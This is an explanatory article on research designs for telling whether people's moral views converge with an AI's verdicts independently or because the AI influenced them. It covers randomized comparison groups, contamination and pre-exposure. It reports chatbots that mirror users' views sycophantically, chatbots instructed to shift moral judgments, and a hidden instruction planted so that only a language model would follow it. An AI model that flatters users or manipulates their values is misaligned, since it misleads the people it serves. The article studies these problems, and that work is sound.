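# Study designs that separate independent moral convergence from AI influence

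## What separates convergence from influence

Chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, now give moral advice. When people later come to share a chatbot's moral judgment, they may have been influenced by it, or they may have reached the same judgment anyway. Researchers can tell these explanations apart only with particular study designs, most of which are older than chatbots. Few studies have tested this directly for AI moral judgments, so much of the evidence comes from related experiments on political persuasion and everyday moral advice.

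In a hypothetical case, an AI assistant tells anyone who asks that it is wrong to keep a dog in a home where it will spend most weekdays alone. This is the AI verdict, the moral judgment an AI gives on a question. At first, only four in ten of the assistant's users agree with the verdict. A year later, seven in ten do. An admirer of the system might conclude that the AI had identified something its users had missed and now recognize.

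That may be so, but the same figures have several other possible explanations. A campaign by vets may have changed minds that year, including those of people who never opened the app. The assistant may be persuasive enough to have convinced its users of the opposite view. Some people may have adopted the verdict because it came from a source they consider clever. Users who found the assistant preachy may have left, and others may tell a survey what they think the company wants to hear. Agreement is evidence that a verdict is good only to the extent that people would have been less likely to agree with a bad one. If a persuasive system would have gotten seven in ten users to agree even with a bad verdict, the figure is not evidence that the verdict is good.

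People and models can also agree on a verdict for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), a comparison of human and machine answers to moral judgment tasks, found that models can often match the majority human answer and still differ systematically in the moral grounds they express. Someone who comes to accept the dog verdict may be thinking of the dog's distress or of the neighbours who have to listen to it.

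### Two quantities

Picture each user at the end of the year in two versions of that year. In one, the user has seen neither the AI verdict nor the AI's arguments for it; write the person's judgment there as Y(0). In the other, the user has met them; write that judgment as Y(A). Score a judgment 1 if the person says that leaving the dog alone is wrong and 0 if the person says it is acceptable, so that an average over many people is the share who agree with the AI. Then:

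AI influence = average of [Y(A) − Y(0)]

Independent convergence = average Y(0) at the end − average Y(0) at the start

At the start nobody has seen the verdict, so everyone's opening judgment counts as a Y(0). The two quantities sum to the total change among people who used the AI. The definitions work equally well on a rating scale, with points in place of shares.

Under Y(0), the person still reads the news, argues with friends and otherwise lives as usual. Holland (1986) stressed in *Statistics and Causal Inference* that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. The size of the AI's influence is therefore undefined until someone specifies the alternative, which could be no conversation, a chat with the same AI about holidays, or the same argument from a neighbour.

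No one can observe both the moral judgment a person makes after exposure to AI and the one that person would have made without it. This is an instance of what Holland called the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. In his example, a fourth grader spends a year on a new arithmetic programme and is tested in the summer, so the child never gets a score for that year under the old programme.

Holland describes two ways around the problem. The first is to try both conditions on the same object in turn, as laboratory scientists often can and as anyone does with a light switch. This requires that the object's untreated response stay constant over time and that the earlier trial not affect the later one. Moral opinion is unlikely to meet either requirement. If researchers survey users before and after a year with the AI and attribute the difference to the AI, they assume that opinion would otherwise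 have stayed the same, which is the point in dispute. Arguments that users have heard from the AI can also keep affecting their opinions after they stop using it.

The statistical approach estimates an average effect across people instead of the effect on each person. The researcher measures the average of Y(A) in one group and the average of Y(0) in another, then subtracts the second from the first. This works if the two groups would have ended up alike without the AI. That assumption is reasonable when people are randomly assigned to encounter the AI or not, because traits such as age, politics and readiness to change one's mind then have no systematic connection with the group a person is in.

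Large AI persuasion experiments already work this way. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes one in which more than 42,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with 19 language models. Compared with a control group, their attitudes moved by about 10 points on a 0–100 scale. This estimates the average Y(A) − Y(0) for political questions, not for moral verdicts as such.

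AI researchers drew the same distinction before chatbots became common, in work on recommender systems, the software that chooses what a social media or video feed shows. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared the changes in taste that a recommender causes with what they called natural preference shifts. Their ideal baseline was a user who could take in all available content and choose freely among it. No such user exists, so they substituted a recommender that picks items at random, and they tested the method on simulated users. Any real group used to represent Y(0) is likewise an approximation.

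### A worked example

In an invented example using the dog verdict, researchers question a large sample, find that 40% agree with the AI, and randomly assign people to three groups. The first group spends the year in ordinary life and reflection, without encountering the AI on this question, and ends at 55% agreement. The second reads the AI's argument for its verdict and ends at 70%. The third reads an equally skilled AI argument that leaving the dog is acceptable and ends at 35%.

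Among people who read the argument for the verdict, agreement rose by 30 points:

70 − 40 = (55 − 40) + (70 − 55) = 15 + 15

Half of the rise from 40% to 70% agreement is independent convergence, since people reached 55% unaided, and the other half is AI influence. An observer who saw only the 40% and the 70% would credit the AI with twice its real effect. The same observer would underestimate the opposing argument, which left agreement at 35%, only 5 points below the starting level but 20 points below the unaided level. In both groups, a majority ended on the side the AI argued for, with 70% supporting the verdict in one and 65% opposing it in the other.

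Without random assignment, a comparison of people who use the AI with people who don't can mistake existing differences between them for the AI's influence. Suppose half the population is eager to use the AI and would have reached 65% unaided, while the other half avoids it and would have reached 45%. The overall unaided figure is still 55%. If only the eager half reads the AI's argument, and it adds the same 15 points, they end at 80% and the avoiders stay at 45%. Of that 35-point gap, 15 points come from the AI and 20 from the difference that already existed between the groups. Holland called this raw gap the prima facie causal effect. He showed that when a treatment adds the same amount to everyone, the raw gap equals the true effect plus the difference the groups would have shown without the treatment.

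Random assignment removes that systematic difference, but the groups can still differ by chance. With 400 people in each group, the estimate of 15 points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 22 points. With 50 in each group, the interval is about −4 to 34 points, so the study could not rule out that the AI had no effect.

Even a perfect experiment of this kind cannot show which individuals the AI moved. Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences*, sort people by how they would answer with and without a message. Some would agree either way, some would agree only with the message, some would disagree either way, and some contrarians would agree only without it. Group percentages do not determine how many people belong to each type. The two columns below show different mixes of types that both produce 55% agreement without the AI and 70%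 with it.

| Type of person | If nobody reacts against the AI | If as many as possible do |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees either way | 55% | 25% |
| Agrees only after the AI's argument | 15% | 45% |
| Disagrees either way | 30% | 0% |
| Agrees unless the AI argues for it | 0% | 30% |

The averages would look the same whether the AI changed the answers of 15% of people or 75%. Jun and Lee call the assumption behind the middle column "no backlash" and note that it can fail when people find a message manipulative.

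Under that assumption, their formulas give two more figures. The AI persuaded a third (15/45) of the 45% who would not have agreed unaided. Of the 70% who agree after reading the argument, about 21% (15/70) agree because of it. If some people react against the AI, these figures are minimums, and the true ones could be as high as 100% and 64%. A user who now thinks the dog verdict is right cannot tell from these figures whether the AI is the reason. The unaided 15-point rise is also a net figure. Perhaps 20% of people came to agree during the year while 5% stopped agreeing.

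Both quantities also depend on when they are measured. Suppose the unexposed group would have reached 70% on its own after five years, while the group that read the argument stayed at 70%. The AI's influence is then 15 points after one year and zero after five, because it only made the change happen sooner.

### Three questions about one change

People who ask whether an AI "changed minds" often conflate three questions: whether the AI caused the change, whether people were persuaded by its reasons or deferred to it, and whether it would have been as persuasive arguing for the opposite verdict.

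There is fairly direct evidence that chatbots can shift moral judgments. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments and four with a control agent. Ratings shifted after the persuasive conversations, towards both stricter and more lenient judgments, but did not change after the control conversations. Holland's problem remains, because each participant had both kinds of conversation but never about the same scenario. The study therefore compares averages over scenarios and never observes both Y(0) and Y(A) for the same person and scenario. The sample is also small, but a change that appears after only one kind of conversation is hard to attribute to the passage of time.

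Deference means adopting a verdict because a source gave it rather than because of the reasons offered, and many moral philosophers distrust it even when the source is right. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, asked British participants about everyday dilemmas, such as whether to break a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle after getting a better offer online. Participants shifted towards the AI's recommendation about as much when it came with neutral filler as when it came with good reasons. The AI clearly influenced them, but there is little sign that its arguments caused the shift. Reasons and deference may also both influence the same person, who finds a reason fairly good and trusts the source enough to accept the verdict.

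In the dog example, the AI also persuaded people of the opposite verdict, moving them 20 points against its own verdict and only 15 points towards it. If the opposing argument had left the 55% unchanged, one could suspect that something particular to the verdict, rather than general skill at arguing, explained the AI's success. But success on both sides does not imply trickery, because a capable advocate can find honest reasons for either answer to a hard question, and people can respond to those reasons sensibly.

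Almost any combination of answers is possible. People might defer completely to an AI on a question and still not change their view, because they already agreed with it. An AI might also change people's views a lot by giving reasons they understood and weighed, then do the same for the opposite view the next day. A single measure of persuasion cannot distinguish these cases.

### Independence is neither legitimacy nor truth

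AI influence isn't necessarily bad. Suppose the AI mentions that some dogs bark and pace for hours when left alone, and an owner who had never considered what her dog does all day thinks it over and changes her mind. Her Y(0) is 0 and her Y(A) is 1, so this is AI influence by definition, but people also learn this way from friends and books. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. Both would count towards the 15 points. Unaided change isn't inherently better, since fashion, propaganda or a bad week can move Y(0).

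Some people want to be influenced. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues against preventing recommenders from ever changing users' tastes, because users often consent to the change. On this view, users' meta-preferences, their preferences about what their own preferences should be, should guide the system. Someone who asks an AI to challenge her complacency about animals has given that kind of consent, unlike someone who asks for help with a dog-sitting rota.

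Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, likewise hold that deference is not harmful in itself. They look for harm in value judgments that are not authentic to the person's own values. In 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, they found severe potential for such distortion, meaning users who systematically hand their moral judgment to the AI, in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. They detected no case in which the distortion had demonstrably happened, but they warn against taking reassurance from this, since a transcript seldom shows what the user's own values are. It doesn't show Y(0) either, because a log of conversations, however large, contains only people who talked to the AI.

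Independent convergence does not prove that a moral verdict is correct either. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) argues that even if universal moral truths exist, humans and AI might agree on only a few moral statements, because either side could be badly mistaken. A model and a population may also share an error, because language models learn from human writing. At most, the 15 unaided points could support the claim that people move toward the AI's verdict on their own. That bears on endorsement, which here means agreeing with a verdict after a chance to reflect on it. A study can measure endorsement, but whether the dog owner does wrong is a question for moral argument.

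### Rival explanations and the designs that test them

Researchers estimate Y(0) from an unexposed group, whose members have seen neither the AI's verdict nor its arguments on the question. They often give this group a placebo conversation with an AI on an unrelated subject, so that merely having talked to a machine cannot explain the difference between groups. Contamination occurs when the unexposed group meets the AI or its arguments outside the researchers' control, through friends, the news or a chatbot at home. If contamination raised the unexposed group in the dog study from 50% to 55%, the AI's true influence would be 20 points, but researchers would measure only 15 and wrongly attribute the other 5 to independent convergence.

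Sometimes the user influences the AI instead. In mirroring, the AI gives a verdict that matches what the user already thinks, and researchers can detect this only with a record of the user's earlier view. Participants may also react to the word "AI" itself, so blinding keeps them from knowing whether an argument came from an AI or a person. When participants read arguments on both sides, counterbalancing varies the order between them so that order cannot explain the result. A demand effect arises when participants answer as they think the researchers want. This is a particular risk on moral questions, where people can often guess the approved answer.

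Researchers with several groups, questions and dates to choose from may notice a pattern and then persuade themselves that they had expected it. Preregistration, the public recording of predictions and the analysis plan before the data are collected, lets readers tell which patterns were predicted. Landes and colleagues preregistered the second and third of their three studies. In the third, patently absurd reasons moved participants away from the AI's recommendation. The team had not predicted this result, so they advise readers to interpret it cautiously.

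| Rival explanation for the rise from 40% to 70% | Design that addresses it |
|---|---|
| People would have changed their minds anyway | Random assignment with an unexposed group |
| The AI repeated what users already thought | Recording views before the AI speaks |
| People reacted to the source's label | Blinding |
| People deferred to the verdict and ignored the reasons | Giving verdicts without reasons, and reasons without verdicts |
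| The AI could have argued people into either view | Equally strong arguments on both sides, in counterbalanced order |
| The change was a passing one | Asking again weeks or months later |
| People said what the researchers wanted to hear | Donations, choices and other behaviour |
| AI arguments had already reached the comparison group | Panels that deliberate without AI |
| Researchers found the pattern first and the prediction afterwards | Preregistered forecasts |

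## Comparison groups that have not met the AI

Researchers can fill an unexposed group's time in several ways, and the choice changes what the study measures. Keeping the group unexposed gets harder as more people use chatbots.

### What each comparison group measures

In a hypothetical 20-minute version of the dog study, 40% of participants agree at the start that leaving the dog alone most weekdays is wrong. One group discusses the question with an AI that argues that it is, and 60% of that group agree afterwards. The table gives invented results for four possible comparison groups.

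| What the comparison group does | Agreement afterwards | AI group's lead | What could produce the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no contact with the researchers between surveys | 40% | 20 points | Chatting with a machine, thinking about the dog, the AI's case |
| Chats with an AI about holidays | 42% | 18 points | Thinking about the dog, the AI's case |
| Thinks and writes about the question alone | 48% | 12 points | The AI's case |
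| Reads a person's argument for the same verdict | 56% | 4 points | Whatever the AI adds to a human argument |

Only the people who considered the question on their own can show independent convergence, which here is 8 points (48 − 40). A researcher who had only the placebo group would put convergence at 2 points and attribute 18 to the AI. But the placebo group talked about holidays and had no reason to reconsider the question about the dog. A group that researchers leave alone for a year may reflect on the question in ordinary life, but 20 minutes is too short for that. The people who read the human argument can't show what people conclude unaided either, because they read a case for the AI's verdict. Comparing them with the AI group shows whether the AI persuades better than a person does.

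Most AI persuasion experiments use some kind of placebo. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, the control chatbot discussed only non-moral topics and left ratings unchanged. Participants found it about as likeable and convincing as the persuasive chatbot, so the appeal of talking to an AI is unlikely to explain the shifts in the scenarios where the chatbot tried to persuade them. The design does not show what the same people would have concluded if they had spent those minutes thinking alone about a scenario, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative.

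Some placebos involve no conversation. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), comparison participants watched a video unrelated to politics or browsed a blank page. Any lead the AI group has over them includes both the effect of having a conversation and the effect of what the AI said.

Researchers can separate more of these ingredients by running several comparison groups in one trial. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes a trial with 1,982 US adults. Half discussed their conspiracy beliefs with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for at least five rounds, a quarter read static information, and a quarter talked with the same model about an irrelevant subject. Comparing the two dialogue groups isolates the effect of the subject matter, while comparing the relevant dialogue with the static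 information shows what conversation adds. The trial lacked a fourth group that thought about the belief on their own, which would have completed the comparisons.

*Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) has the nearest thing to a comparison group that has not met the AI. In the study, 527 Americans argued for or against their own view on a political issue, such as postal voting. Most argued with a chatbot, but 58 wrote an essay alone. Among people defending their own view, those with a chatbot moved 0.43 standard deviations further towards the other side than the essay writers did. When people argued against their own view, the chatbot moved their opinions no more than the essay did.

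The second result points to a problem with placebo groups. Building the opposing case gives people much of what a chatbot would have supplied, so a study that compared the chatbot with small talk could have credited it with changes of opinion that people can produce by themselves. The comparison is imprecise because there were only 58 essay writers, split between two tasks. Being told which side to argue also differs from being free to make up one's mind.

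A better reflection group for the dog study would see the same screen and text box as the AI group, spend the same time and answer an open prompt, such as "Write down what you think about this, and why". The prompt would be open because a list of considerations would introduce the researchers' own arguments. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for experiments on how AI access affects people, recommends matching the interface in this way and justifying the choice of control condition. It also warns that people who know they are missing out on the AI may make less effort out of resentment, or work harder to prove a point.

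A comparison group prompted to think for 20 minutes about a moral question involving a neighbour's dog spends longer on it than most people would. Its answers estimate what people conclude when prompted to reflect, which may differ from how opinion would change without prompting. People also normally work out moral questions by talking to each other. To study that process, researchers need panels that deliberate without AI.

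### Participants who consult a chatbot anyway

People who are told not to use AI may use it anyway. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to solve a business problem in writing, with or without a built-in AI assistant. They were studying productivity, but they measured contamination with unusual care. They told everyone not to consult outside sources, recorded whether participants left the page, and saved a copy of each answer every minute.

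In the control group, 31% left the page during the task. The researchers checked those participants for traces of AI, such as emojis, bullet-point formatting or fragments of a chatbot conversation, and found them for 6% of the control group. Another 7% left the page and then added text in bursts as large as those of participants using the assistant. An estimated 13% therefore used AI against instructions. In the group with the assistant, 84% used it, so assignment to that group raised AI use by about 70 percentage points.

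This method detects pasted text, but it misses a control participant who reads a chatbot's answer on a phone and then types her own version, because her typing shows no burst of words. This matters more for moral questions than for business problems, because reading the argument is enough to expose her to the AI's influence, and she may then only click a number from 1 to 7.

For online research more broadly, the best evidence is from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They surveyed 2,500 workers on Prolific, which recruits paid participants for many of the experiments in this field. Of the roughly 500 workers they asked directly whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a Prolific study, 11.3% said yes.

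The other 2,000 or so took part in a list experiment, which lets people report something sensitive without revealing their individual answer. Some respondents see three harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. Others see the same three plus the sensitive one. If the average counts were 1.20 and 1.34, for example, the extra 0.14 would mean that the sensitive statement is true of about 14% of people. Sehgal and colleagues used a double version, in which everyone answered two lists but saw the sensitive statement in only one. They averaged the two resulting estimates and got 14.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.7% to 18.7%. The difference from the direct question was not statistically significant, so there is no clear sign that people were hiding their AI use out of embarrassment.

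Participants may have forgotten using ChatGPT, though. The researchers also obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least weekly and matched them against 712,930 of their Prolific submissions. Of these people, 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once. About 63% of the survey sample were also weekly users, and if they behaved the same way, about 43% of the whole sample would have used it on a study, three times what the list experiment suggests. The groups aren't fully comparable, because the people who shared their histories were unusually experienced, averaging about 1,750 submissions each. But someone could easily forget a single lapse among so many, and a list experiment doesn't correct for forgetting.

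The problem looks much smaller when measured per submission. ChatGPT contributed to just 1% of submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those. At that rate, contamination would hardly affect an average study. But assistance was more common in longer and better-paid tasks, which may partly explain why it was so much more common in the demanding task in Argentina. Over half of the assisted submissions involved subjective answers, such as attitudes or evaluations, which moral studies also collect. The 1% also excludes help from other chatbots, which three-quarters of the workers used at least monthly, and anything the workers had asked ChatGPT about the subject before the study began.

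### Correcting for unwanted use

When researchers know roughly how many people in each group used AI, they can correct for it. Suppose that in a moral study with the rates of use found in Argentina, agreement with the AI verdict ends up 7 points higher in the group assigned to the AI. This is the difference as assigned, which statisticians call the intention-to-treat effect. About 13% of participants would have used AI in either group and about 16% in neither. Assignment changed nothing for them, so the whole 7 points must come from the remaining 70% or so:

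7 points = 0.70 × average effect among people whose use changed

Average effect = 7 ÷ 0.70 = 10 points

The sum is easy, but it depends on several assumptions:

- Chance alone decided who went into which group.
- Assignment affected judgments only by changing AI use. A control participant who resents missing the AI and answers carelessly breaks this assumption.
- Nobody did the reverse of what the researchers asked, for example by consulting a chatbot only because of the ban on it.
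- No participant's assignment affected another participant's judgment.
- The researchers measured use correctly, and "use" meant much the same thing in both groups.

The last assumption is doubtful for moral questions. The study's AI argues that leaving the dog is wrong, while a control participant's own chatbot may lay out both sides or reassure her that the dog will be fine. Errors in detecting AI use also affect the corrected estimate. If 23% of the control group had used AI rather than 13%, the gap in use would be about 60 points and the corrected effect nearly 12. The correction also widens the confidence interval. If the interval around the 7 points ran from 2 to 12, the one around the 10 points would run from about 3 to 17.

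The 10-point effect applies to people whose AI use the study changed. It may not hold for those who would have found a chatbot anyway. If researchers assume the effect is the same for them, they can also adjust the estimate of independent convergence. For example, if 13% of the comparison group used AI and it moved them by 10 points on average, it added 1.3 points to the group's final figure. An apparent unaided rise of 15 points would really be 13.7.

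Cruces and colleagues wanted the effect of having access to AI, so their main result is the difference as assigned. They note that use in the control group makes this a conservative estimate when the alternative is no access at all. The 2026 guidelines also put the difference as assigned first and use the corrected figure as a check on it. That order seems right, since the correction grows with the problem it is meant to fix. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment with customer service staff at the Chinese company Alibaba, reports effects of using an AI assistant about four times as large as the effects of having access to it. When so few people's behaviour responds to their assignment, the error from any small violation of the assumptions is also multiplied by about four.

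### People who had met the AI before the study

More than a billion people now use AI, and some of them will have asked it moral questions about their dogs. Random assignment spreads these people evenly across the groups, so the comparison remains fair, but it now estimates the effect of one more exposure on people who have already had some. The 40% who agree at the start include people whom the AI persuaded before the study. If members of the reflection group remember a chatbot's argument and find it more convincing on reflection, researchers will record their change of mind as independent.

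Researchers can create a comparison group by taking AI away from people who normally use it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI web addresses and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT messages from any device. Among those who completed the final survey, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group complied fully. The researchers argue that such studies will become more necessary as people who don't use AI become rarer.

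The study measured loneliness and social contact, not moral views, but its design could also be used for moral questions. It admitted only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which leaves out those most attached to it. By the end, 26% of the one-day group had dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, so the people who remained in each group might no longer have been alike. The two-week group also saw more people in person, and some of them asked friends and family questions they would otherwise have asked a chatbot. In a moral study, the influence of those friends and relatives would reasonably count as part of Y(0), because asking other people is part of life without the AI. Two weeks of abstinence can't make anyone forget what they learned from AI in the previous two years, so the design estimates only the effect of recent use, and the effects of earlier use remain in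 both groups.

### Arguments that travel through other people

A participant in the comparison group who has never used a chatbot may still encounter its argument through a sister who has, a column that a journalist drafted with AI help, or an AI summary above her search results. Usage logs will not record this exposure, and she may not know that the argument came from an AI.

Individual randomisation fails here in two ways. Participants who talked to the AI may pass its arguments to friends or colleagues in the comparison group, which shrinks the difference between the groups. The effect of arguments that reach the whole public is harder to detect, because they shift both groups equally and leave the difference unchanged. If AI-assisted articles had persuaded 10% of the country, a perfectly run experiment could still find that talking to the AI has no effect, because both groups had already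 heard its arguments. The researchers would then count that 10% as independent convergence.

The 2026 guidelines recommend randomising whole groups of people who talk to each other when influence can spread between participants. Researchers could give the AI to some villages or schools and not to others, so that most conversations about it take place among people in the same study group. The difference between communities with and without the AI then includes both what it told people directly and what they passed on, which is closer to what happens when a society adopts the technology. Such a study needs many communities and many more participants than one that randomises individuals. It also can't keep out national newspapers, search engines or social media, which reach communities in both groups.

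Researchers could look for populations with little exposure to AI, such as remote communities or people who have never gone online. Their views would come closer to Y(0), the outcome without AI influence. But these people also tend to differ from chatbot users in age, schooling, religion and how they keep animals, so the way their views develop may be a poor guide to how other people's would develop without AI. Randomly assigning AI access within such a population would give a clean estimate of its effect on that population, but it would also end the population's isolation, so the experiment could be run only once.

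Giving people access to AI may not be enough to expose them to it. As Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) recount in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Chen and Yang randomly gave Chinese internet users tools to bypass censorship. Access alone did not increase their demand for uncensored information, but access with encouragement to use it changed what they knew and believed about politics. A study that introduces AI to people who have had little exposure to it would probably also need to encourage them to use it and record who did.

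### Bans, outages and launches

Governments and companies occasionally change people's access to AI for reasons unrelated to anyone's moral views, which gives researchers something close to an experiment. Italy's data protection authority, for example, blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023. Researchers could compare how moral views changed in Italy and in similar countries over the same weeks, a method called difference-in-differences. The method assumes that, without the ban, views in Italy would have changed as they did in the other countries.

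Kreitmeir and Raschky compared software developers in Italy with those in Austria and France before and after Italy's ChatGPT ban. Among Italian developers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a software release fell by about half in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered. Other measures of their output showed no clear change. Italians also turned to tools that disguise a user's location. *Beyond Code* (2025) also studied software development, using France and Portugal as the comparison. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) points out that rival chatbots stayed available throughout and that Italy lifted the ban in late April. The ban therefore made one chatbot inconvenient to use for about four weeks but did not create a population unexposed to AI.

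Other events can be used in a similar way. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) treats ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 as the shock and compares courses where AI could easily do the students' work with courses where it couldn't. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* examines Reddit users' reactions to a worldwide ChatGPT outage in December 2024.

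None of these studies measured moral views. An outage is too short to change many of them, and the Italian ban could at best have tested whether a month with less AI slowed people's movement towards its verdicts. The launch is more promising, because researchers could take long-running surveys that cover many moral questions and sort the questions by how often people now bring them to chatbots. They could then check whether the trend in opinion on the popular questions shifted towards the AI verdicts after 2022 while the trend on the others stayed the same. They would have to assume that nothing else changed opinion on the popular questions in those years, but people often ask chatbots about subjects in the news.

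### What researchers can do about contamination

The easiest safeguard is to record signs of AI use during the study. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment that flagged anyone who copied text from the page during a task, a likely first step towards pasting it into a chatbot. In the conspiracy study, researchers planted a hidden instruction that only a language model would follow and excluded ten cases that followed it. For *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), researchers gave students ChatGPT accounts that recorded how many prompts they sent, then used random assignment to estimate the effect of actual use. Each method can miss some AI use, since participants can photograph the screen, type out a chatbot's answer themselves, or use another account. Together, the methods still provide the usage figures needed for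 the correction.

Researchers can also ask participants about their other reading. *Exposure to Content Written by Large Language Models Can Reduce Stigma* (2025), a study of attitudes to opioid addiction, asked participants whether they had read about the subject elsewhere since enrolling. Their answers had no statistically significant relationship with changes in attitude. This is mildly reassuring, but people who read about a subject differ from people who don't, and a yes-or-no answer can't show what they read or who wrote it.

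Supervised sessions, with phones left outside the room, stop people from consulting a chatbot during a study. This works well for a 20-minute experiment and would have removed most of the problem that Cruces and colleagues faced. But it doesn't remove the influence of what participants read last month, and nobody can supervise a comparison group for a year.

Researchers can rule out earlier exposure to the specific question by inventing a dilemma that nobody has read about or put to a chatbot, such as a duty towards an animal that doesn't exist. Participants may still apply general principles they picked up from AI, for example that an animal's boredom counts as suffering. People also tend to hold weaker opinions about invented cases, so the AI may sway them more easily than it would on a familiar question. Finally, the convergence that matters to society concerns real questions.

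Surveys from before November 2022 sampled large populations that had not encountered ChatGPT, which no new study can do. Suppose agreement with the dog verdict rose steadily from 30% in 2012 to 40% in 2022. At that rate, it would reach 44% in 2026. If the real figure is 52%, the extra 8 points are a rough upper limit on what AI added, provided that nothing else would have slowed the earlier trend. The 8 points would also include the effects of other events, such as a pandemic that changed how many people own dogs and work from home. Few old surveys asked the exact question, and a small change in wording can shift answers by more than 8 points.

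The rise before 2022 would be independent convergence in the strict sense, since people moved towards a view before any chatbot had given it to them. But a model trained on that decade's arguments may have learned its view of lonely dogs from the same people who now appear to confirm it.

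## Recording people's views before the AI speaks

Comparison groups show whether people moved towards an AI's verdict if the verdict stays the same for everyone. In ordinary conversation, it may vary with how each person describes the situation. Suppose one dog owner asks a chatbot whether a dog that sleeps all day really minds being alone, and another writes that she feels awful every time she shuts the door. If the chatbot tells the first owner that leaving the dog alone is fine and the second that it is wrong, both will agree with it without having changed their minds.

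This kind of mirroring could produce the whole rise in the dog example. Suppose 40 of 100 users think that leaving the dog is wrong, and the AI says the same when it knows nothing about the user. It gives that verdict to those 40 but switches to the user's view for half of the 60 who disagree. Now 70 of the 100 agree with the verdict they received. A company that compares the 40 with the 70 will see a 30-point convergence, although nobody has changed their opinion.

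Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, worked out why agreement with such a system is circular. Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to agree with or flatter its user, and mirroring is the form of it that matters most here. Imagine a person who has seen some evidence, d₀, and tells a chatbot which hypothesis she favours. An unbiased chatbot would reply with a fresh example from the world. A sycophantic one replies with an example, d₁, of the kind she would expect to see if she were right. She takes it as independent evidence and updates her beliefs. Averaged over the hypotheses that people favour and the examples they get back, the result for any hypothesis h is:

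average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

People who keep asking a chatbot grow surer of what they first said, even though the group has learned nothing. Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people who tried to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6 (all the numbers had to be even) while a chatbot supplied more sequences. The rule was found by 29.5% of people given random sequences, but by only 5.9% of those using an unmodified GPT-5.1. Confidence in the GPT-5.1 group rose about as much as it did among people using a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic. A moral question has no hidden rule to check answers against, but a user who hears her own opinion back is in the same position.

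### Measuring mirroring step by step

Researchers first record what each person thinks, how confident she is and preferably why. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) describes a survey that did most of this to study influence from other people. Participants gave a verdict and a confidence rating on each of two everyday dilemmas before learning how others had judged them. A control group never learned how others had judged the dilemmas. Researchers should ask about confidence separately because an AI that mirrors a person's view can make her more confident without changing her verdict.

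A rating scale is better than a yes-or-no question for recording people's initial views. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models arguments about 78 moral dilemmas, for positions at various distances from the models' own. When the position was one or two points away on a seven-point scale, the models moved 30% to 50% of the way toward it. When it was four or more points away, they moved only 7% to 24% of the way. A yes-or-no baseline would not separate people who disagree mildly with an AI from those who disagree strongly, even though the AI accommodates mild disagreement more readily.

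Next, the researchers obtain the AI verdict in a new conversation that contains nothing about the user, with the memory feature off and a neutral question about "an owner" instead of "I". They should use the version that participants will use and ask it many times, since models don't always give the same answer twice. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, sent the same conflicts to four models through the consumer apps and through the programming interfaces that most researchers use. They counted how often a model cleared both parties to the same quarrel, for example a teenager annoyed that his mother went out without making dinner, and then the mother. ChatGPT did this 24 percentage points more often in the app. DeepSeek did it less often in the app, at 43% compared with 82% through the programming interface. Clearing both parties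 isn't always inconsistent, because sometimes nobody is to blame, but that can't explain why the rate differs between the app and the programming interface.

Finally, the researchers randomise whether the AI sees the user's recorded view before it gives its verdict. Then:

Mirroring = share of AI verdicts that match the user's view when the AI sees it − share that match when it does not

In the dog example, this is 70 − 40 = 30 points. The researchers can also compare users' views in the two groups afterwards to see how the mirroring affected them. An AI that mirrors users loses the chance to persuade those who disagree with it, so it may look more popular but have less influence on verdicts.

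The main difficulty is keeping the user's view from the AI in the second group. A user who types "my poor dog" has already revealed her view. The AI in that group therefore has to give its verdict before the user writes anything, or answer a question the researchers wrote.

### How far moral verdicts bend

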